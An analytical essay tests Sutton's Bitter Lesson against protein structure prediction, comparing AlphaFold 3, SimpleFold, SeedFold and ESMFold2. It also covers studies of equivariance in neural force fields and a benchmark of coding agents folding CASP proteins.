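AlphaFold 3 supports Sutton only if a more general design did better because it could use more computation. Abramson and colleagues give no total for training computation in the main text of their paper, but the number of training samples allows a rough comparison. NVIDIA puts AlphaFold 2's training at 10 million samples. AlphaFold 3 used 256 samples per step and took 60,000 steps to reach 97 per cent of the initial training stage's maximum accuracy on how proteins fit together. That is more than 15 million samples before fine-tuning. AlphaFold 3 probably had the longer training run, but samples are a poor measure of computation because the two networks use different amounts of it per sample.

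The wider field does not suggest a great leap in computation either. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), found that the computation used to train biology models rose steeply from 2017 to 2021 and then grew more slowly. Epoch AI, the research group that published their analysis, estimates that the top protein language models use about ten times as much training computation as specialised models such as AlphaFold. Carlos Outeiral, another reviewer of the AlphaFold 2 paper, estimates in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* (2026) that training AlphaFold 2 would cost about $80,000 at current prices, and concludes that computation is not the main thing holding the field back.

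AlphaFold 3's training points to a shortage of data. Abramson and colleagues saw some of its abilities peak early and then decline while others were still improving. They think the network was probably overfitting, or learning the peculiarities of a few examples instead of general patterns. They responded by changing how often each kind of data appeared and stopping training at the best overall point. More computation on the same examples would not have solved this problem.

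AlphaFold 3 also had newer data. It learned from structures released up to September 2021, whereas AlphaFold 2 used the same structures as AlphaFold 1, which competed in 2018. Abramson and colleagues do not compare the old and new structure modules with equal data and computation, so their results cannot show how much the simpler design contributed. Their conclusion that the right deep-learning frameworks can "massively reduce the amount of data required" is closer to Jumper's view than to Sutton's.

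Extra computation helps AlphaFold 3 with antibodies. Users can run the program many times from different random starting numbers and keep the prediction with the highest confidence score. For antibodies bound to their targets, this prediction kept improving as the number of runs rose from 5 to 1,000. This is a form of search, one of the two methods Sutton recommends. But the team saw no such large improvement for other kinds of molecules. Taking five diffusion samples per run instead of one also made no significant difference, so the benefit came from rerunning the whole network, including its specialised trunk.

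### Errors that came with the new design

Abramson and colleagues report that AlphaFold 3 sometimes gets a molecule's chirality, or handedness, wrong. A molecule can differ from its mirror image as a left hand differs from a right. Of the program's PoseBusters predictions, 4.4 per cent violated chirality, even though it receives reference structures with the correct handedness and its ranking of predictions includes a penalty for such errors. The program also occasionally places atoms on top of one another, and in some complexes of identical proteins whole chains overlapped. A ranking penalty made these clashes rarer but did not eliminate them.

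The diffusion module also tended to generate compact, plausible-looking structure for disordered regions, which are stretches of protein with no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 draws these regions as long loose ribbons. The team greatly reduced the problem by adding AlphaFold-Multimer's predictions to the training data, so that AlphaFold 3 could learn to imitate the ribbons. The plainer system thus depended on its more specialised predecessor for part of its training.

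Outeiral also doubts that AlphaFold 3 learned much physics from its data. He describes an experiment on an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Researchers replaced every residue in the binding pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed the side chains that hold part of the ATP in place. AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs still put the ATP in the same place. Outeiral takes such failures as a sign that these models rely heavily on resemblance to known proteins, and writes that "the architecture changed, the paradigm did not". Abramson and colleagues partly confirm this, reporting that AlphaFold 3's accuracy falls on proteins with few known relatives, much as AlphaFold-Multimer's does. But they take the improvement on antibodies as evidence that the network can model some chemistry and physics without information from the alignment.

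### Why the team changed the design

Jumper says that many of AlphaFold 2's ablations informed the design of AlphaFold 3. Removing IPA had caused only a small loss in accuracy, so the team concluded that equivariance was not very important. Replacing the raw alignment with pairwise statistics had caused an equally small loss, so they questioned whether the network needed to keep processing the alignment through all 48 blocks. The structures predicted from intermediate blocks suggested that it did not, because after the first few layers the network was mostly refining geometry. The team therefore processed the alignment in only a few blocks and used the simpler Pairformer for the rest, which Jumper says improved performance.

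AlphaFold 3 partly fits Sutton's lesson, since its designers removed components they had built around a biological idea and the program got better. But they cut back only the part that deals with evolution. They kept the part that deals with geometry, including its triangle operations, and did not replace what they removed with a general-purpose network. They also knew what to cut because they had spent years experimenting on this one problem, and a strict reading of the lesson discourages such specialised work.

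Jumper also objects to the common comparison of AlphaFold 3 to diffusion models that generate pictures. Gartenberg, for example, likens it to Google's image generator Imagen. An image generator starts with vague coloured blobs that only later become particular things, and restarting it from a halfway point can turn the same blobs into something different. AlphaFold 3 has no such freedom, because there is usually one correct structure, or a narrow range of them. The diffusion module has to work out how two proteins fit together while the noise is still high, and this is the hardest part of the problem and the part that AlphaFold 2 solved last. Jumper infers that the trunk and the first pass through the diffusion module settle the overall structure, and that the remaining steps fill in details. On this view, AlphaFold 3 is "much closer to AlphaFold two" than to an image generator.

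*Analyzing AlphaFold 3's Diffusion Trajectory* gives some support to this account. Its measurements show that clashes and faulty bonds persist for most of the process, then drop sharply after about step 160, when little noise remains. The late steps evidently make local corrections. The measurements do not show whether the trunk had already determined the overall arrangement, but the antibody results fit that explanation, since rerunning the whole network helped and drawing extra diffusion samples did not.

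The story of a reversal therefore overstates the importance of equivariance. IPA had already mattered little in AlphaFold 2, so its removal does not show that more computation made a crucial piece of expert design unnecessary. The triangle updates and related connections had mattered more, and AlphaFold 3 still has triangle updates in all 48 Pairformer blocks.

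## Whether built-in structure still helps as data and computation grow

AlphaFold 3 dropped a part that had mattered little but kept the pair table and triangle updates. Removing those too would be a more revealing experiment, and a group at Apple has tried it. *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a folding model built from standard transformer blocks, with no alignment, pair table, triangle updates or built-in equivariance. Several members of the group had suggested in 2023 that their program for small molecules might be an example of the Bitter Lesson.

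### A folding model made of standard parts

SimpleFold works much like an image generator, with the protein sequence in place of the caption. Its training method, flow matching, is a close relative of diffusion. The program mixes a known structure x with random noise ε:

xₜ = t x + (1 − t) ε

The network learns to predict x − ε, the direction from the noise to the structure. To fold a new protein, the program starts from pure noise at t = 0 and follows the predicted direction in small steps until t = 1. The team randomly rotated the training structures, as AlphaFold 3's developers did.

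The largest version has 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on about 160,000 experimental structures and nearly 9 million predicted ones. Wang and colleagues tested it on 183 proteins from CAMEO and 70 from the 2020 round of CASP. The table gives mean GDT scores, including those for ESMFold, an earlier program that replaces the alignment with the output of a protein language model. Such a model is a network trained to guess hidden letters in protein sequences.

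| Model | Reads an alignment | Has a pair table | CAMEO | CASP 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Yes | 84.4 | 78.3 |
| ESMFold | No | Yes | 82.6 | 62.2 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | No | No | 80.2 | 63.9 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | No | No | 74.6 | 51.3 |

SimpleFold comes close to AlphaFold 2 on the easier CAMEO proteins but trails by 14 points on the CASP ones. ESMFold is a fairer comparison, because both it and SimpleFold take the output of a protein language model as input instead of an alignment. ESMFold keeps the pair table and triangle updates that SimpleFold omits, yet the two score about the same. This is good evidence that a large plain network can replace those components when the input is similar.

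Larger versions of SimpleFold did better, especially on the harder proteins. Going from 360 million to 3 billion parameters raised the CASP score from 58.5 to 63.9, although the largest model also had about four times as much training data. If the score kept rising at that rate, SimpleFold would need to be nearly 300 times larger to match AlphaFold 2. This is a long extrapolation from a few points, but it suggests that size alone is an inefficient substitute for the alignment.

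SimpleFold also depends heavily on the specialised models whose components it leaves out. Its predicted training structures come from databases produced with AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. AlphaFold 2 used alignments and triangle updates to predict its structures, and SimpleFold learned to reproduce the results. AlphaFold 2 also trained on predicted structures, but those came from an earlier version of the same design. SimpleFold therefore shows that a plain network can learn from the predictions of specialised networks, but not whether it could have learned as much from experimental structures alone.

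SimpleFold relies on a language model, but this is less of a problem for Sutton's argument because the model learned from protein sequences alone. SimpleFold also keeps a little built-in chemistry. A rule-based program supplies a reference shape for each amino acid, and part of the training loss compares distances between nearby atoms.

### Enlarging the specialised design

ByteDance took the opposite approach and enlarged AlphaFold 3's design. In *SeedFold*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared three ways to do this: doubling the number of Pairformer blocks from 48 to 96, doubling the depth of the structure module, and widening the pair table so that each cell held up to 512 numbers instead of 128. Widening the table helped most and deepening the structure module helped least. They explain that the pair table largely determines the structure, which the structure module only translates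 into coordinates. This agrees with Jumper's view that AlphaFold 3 works out most of the structure in its trunk.

The finished model has 923 million parameters and keeps the alignment, the pair table and the triangle updates. On FoldBench, a set of 1,522 molecular structures, it made acceptable predictions for 53.2 per cent of antibody–target pairs, compared with 47.9 per cent for AlphaFold 3. It was slightly better than AlphaFold 3 on other pairs of proteins (74.0 against 72.9 per cent), but worse on small molecules and clearly worse on proteins bound to DNA (72.6 against 79.2 per cent).

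Sutton predicts that the gains from built-in knowledge will level off. In SeedFold, the first doubling of the table's width helped more than the second, which may be an early sign of this, but the specialised design was still improving. Training at the full width, however, ran at less than half the speed of the original width. Zhou and colleagues therefore built a more efficient form of triangle attention that needs less memory. It matched the standard form on most tasks, so at least some of the computing resources the triangles need are due to how engineers implement them, not to the idea itself.

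AlphaFold 3's structure module may need more data as well as more computation because it dropped equivariance. Zhou and colleagues trained SeedFold on 26.5 million structures, 147 times the number of experimental ones they had. AlphaFold 2, which is equivariant, had predicted nearly all of the structures that weren't experimental. They wanted so many because AlphaFold 3's structure module lacks the geometry built into AlphaFold 2's, and general-purpose transformers tend to generalise poorly from small data sets. When they removed the predicted structures partway through training, accuracy on single proteins fell at once.

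### Learning evolution from raw sequences

SimpleFold and SeedFold both learned from AlphaFold 2's predictions. A third approach gets most of its training data from sequences. In May, Biohub (2026), a non-profit research organisation, released ESMC, a protein language model, and ESMFold2, which turns ESMC's output into structures. ESMC learned to predict amino acids in about 2.8 billion sequences. Biohub hypothesises that a network trained on sequences from all of life will pick up the rules by which proteins fold and interact. Alex Rives, its head of science, says the models have learned "a high-fidelity world model of biology".

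Latent Space's podcast episode with Rives, *ESM*, is subtitled "The Bitter Lesson is Coming for Proteins". In their introduction, the hosts argue that alignments, like other inductive biases, hurt generalisation. Their example is antibodies, which mutate rapidly to fit new targets. An antibody and its target have no long shared history in which matching mutations could build up, so an alignment provides little information about where they touch.

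The results on antibodies fit this argument, but only narrowly. According to Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian*, ESMFold2 predicted 50 per cent of FoldBench's antibody–target pairs acceptably without an alignment, while AlphaFold 3 predicted 47 per cent with one. Each figure has a margin of error of 2 points, and the difference is about five of the benchmark's 172 pairs. Giving ESMFold2 an alignment raised its score to 53 per cent, so alignments may help even here, where the hosts expect them to be of little use.

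Another of Neurohive's findings is closer to what Sutton predicts. The predicted structures improved by about the same amount each time the computation used to train the language model was multiplied by a given factor. A general method thus produced better structures from more computation, without any new structural data. The language model also had to learn on its own the statistical patterns that biologists had previously looked for in alignments.

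The network that produces the structures is much less general. According to *ESMC 6B*, Biohub's information page for the language model, the team trained ESMFold2 on top of the finished language model, which it left unchanged. Neurohive describes the rest of the system as a pair table, 48 folding layers and a diffusion transformer, an arrangement much closer to AlphaFold 3 than to SimpleFold. The Latent Space hosts note that the training data include structures made with AlphaFold 2, so the system still depends indirectly on alignments.

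With alignments, ESMFold2 and SeedFold score almost the same on antibodies (both about 53 per cent) and on other protein pairs (76 and 74 per cent). The ESMFold2 team put its extra computation into a general language model and the SeedFold team put its into a wider specialised network, but both kept the pair table.

### Equivariance when data are plentiful

None of these models isolates the effect of equivariance, the feature that started the dispute. Researchers have tested it more directly on force fields, programs that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. Force fields suit Sutton's argument better than proteins do because their training data come from quantum-mechanical calculations, so anyone with more computation can make more data.

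Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, set out to test the belief, which they trace partly to Sutton, that large models can learn symmetries for themselves. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules and found that the error followed a simple formula:

error = F × C^(−γ)

C is the computation used in training, F is a constant, and γ sets how fast the error falls as C grows. For a plain network γ was 0.142, so ten times the computation cut the error by 28 per cent. For the network with the most detailed equivariant features γ was 0.403, and the same increase cut the error by 60 per cent. The two other networks fell in between. The advantage of built-in symmetry grew with scale, the opposite of what Sutton predicted. The result was the same with training time as the measure instead of the number of calculations.

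The four networks differ in more than symmetry, but Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also found that a single design improved when they gave it more detailed equivariant features. Their choice of plain network is a more serious limitation, because they left out standard transformers, which became unstable as they grew. Each model also had to fit on a single GPU.

In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a standard transformer with 1 billion parameters. Given the same data and training computation, it was competitive on some measures with an equivariant network of the type that had done best in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's tests. It also learned some physics that designers usually build in. Attention was strongest between neighbouring atoms, and in the early layers it faded at about 6 to 12 Å, close to the cutoff that specialists choose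 by hand.

Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* that plain networks can be faster and more accurate when the data set is large. They often need more passes through the data, because they have to learn the symmetries first. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (2026) also reports that larger plain networks are more accurate and come closer to exact equivariance.

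Bigi and colleagues also estimate which symmetries a network can reasonably learn from examples. Suppose that the atoms that matter lie within 4 Å of a central atom, and that a shift of 0.1 Å makes a noticeable difference. The number of distinct orientations is then roughly the area of a sphere divided by the area of a small patch:

4π × 4² / 0.1² ≈ 20,000

A large data set can cover that many orientations, especially because similar groups of atoms already appear in it at different angles. But an atom with 30 neighbours has 30 × 29 × … × 1 possible orderings of them, or about 3 × 10³². No practical amount of computation could cover them all, so nearly all modern force fields build in the fact that order doesn't matter. This supports Jumper's remark that rotation is a weak symmetry compared with shuffling. It also adds a limit that Sutton's essay lacks, since a practical amount of computation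 can replace some built-in assumptions but not others.

### Equal parameters or equal computation

Studies of equivariance disagree partly because they define a fair comparison differently. An equivariant network typically uses each parameter several times, for example once for each of many directions in space. Suppose this makes it do ten times as much computation per training example as a plain network with the same number of parameters. If both train on the same examples, the equivariant network gets ten times the computation. If both get equal computation, the plain network can be larger or go through the data ten times as often. The equivariant network may do better in the first comparison and worse in the second. Matching training hours instead of computation can change the result again, because plain networks make better use of GPUs.

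Erik Bekkers, whose group at the University of Amsterdam works on equivariant networks, defended equivariance in a reply to Joshi's blog post. In *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?*, Joshi answers that the comparison used models with the same number of parameters, and that matching computation or elapsed time would be more practical.

The group's paper, *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* (Vadgama, Islam and colleagues, 2025), partly answers this objection. The team built one network whose symmetry they could switch on and off. With full equivariance, 93 per cent of the small molecules it generated were chemically stable, compared with 82 per cent without built-in rotational symmetry. The equivariant version took about ten times as long per pass through the data, but widening the plain versions until they were about as slow did not consistently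 close the gap. However, the team used modest amounts of computation, about nine hours per run in one of the main comparisons, and tested no transformers.

In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (2025), Brehmer and colleagues compared a plain transformer with an equivariant one on simulations of rigid objects. With enough training on rotated copies of the data, the plain transformer learned as much from limited data as the equivariant one. But the equivariant transformer performed better at every computing budget they tested.

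So the advantage of equivariance doesn't come only from comparing networks with equal numbers of parameters. It also isn't universal, since the plain transformer of Kreiman and colleagues performed about as well at equal computation. Whether equivariance helps seems to depend on the task, how well the plain network is engineered, and how long it trains. These studies make dropping equivariance a reasonable engineering choice for AlphaFold 3, but they don't support a general rule that scale makes built-in symmetry unnecessary.

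The physicist Kyle Cranmer offered another explanation in September 2025: building in a symmetry may hurt even when the symmetry is real, because it can make the network harder to train. A network improves through many small adjustments, and a constraint can block some routes to a good solution without ruling out the solution itself. Some results from Vadgama and colleagues are consistent with this. When they broke the symmetry by giving their equivariant network the raw coordinates, its predictions improved for two of three molecular properties and got slightly worse for the third. But the coordinates also gave the network extra information, so easier training may not be the reason. If Cranmer is right, a plain network could beat an equivariant one without learning anything that the symmetry left out.

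### General-purpose models without a folding network

Coding agents, language models that write and run their own programs, are more general than any of these systems. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could predict the structures of proteins from the 2024 round of CASP. The agents had a fixed amount of time and could not use other neural networks, including AlphaFold.

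The best agent, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, reached a mean GDT of 56.9 with access to databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 without it. With the databases, agents came close to AlphaFold 3 on proteins for which a similar structure was already known. When a search found no similar structure, they scored less than half as high as AlphaFold 3. Most of their success came from finding a related structure and adapting it, as human modellers did long before deep learning.

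The contest took place two years before the test, so the agents' training data could have included its published structures. But their mean score of 24.1 without databases suggests that they could not recall many of these structures in detail, since even a poor predicted structure scores above zero on GDT.

These results are a weak test of Sutton's claim because he recommends learning from data, and the rules prevented the agents from using a network trained on protein structures. The results do show that broad training on text and code has not yet made such a network unnecessary.

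OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 models have some ability to design proteins, but success at design would not show that a model can predict structures. A designer can propose many sequences and keep those that work in the laboratory, whereas a structure predictor has to find the shape of one given protein. Of the proteins Biohub designed with ESMFold2, 36 to 88 per cent of the small ones and 15 to 29 per cent of the antibody-like ones bound their targets.

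The agents also had trouble telling good predictions from bad ones. Zheng and colleagues tested whether Rosetta, a long-established modelling program, or a traditional force field could pick the better of two attempts by the same agent, and both did barely better than chance. Search helps only if there is a way to identify good results. AlphaFold 3 improved on antibodies with 1,000 runs because its trained confidence score helped select the better predictions, whereas the hand-written energy formulas gave the agents no comparable guide.
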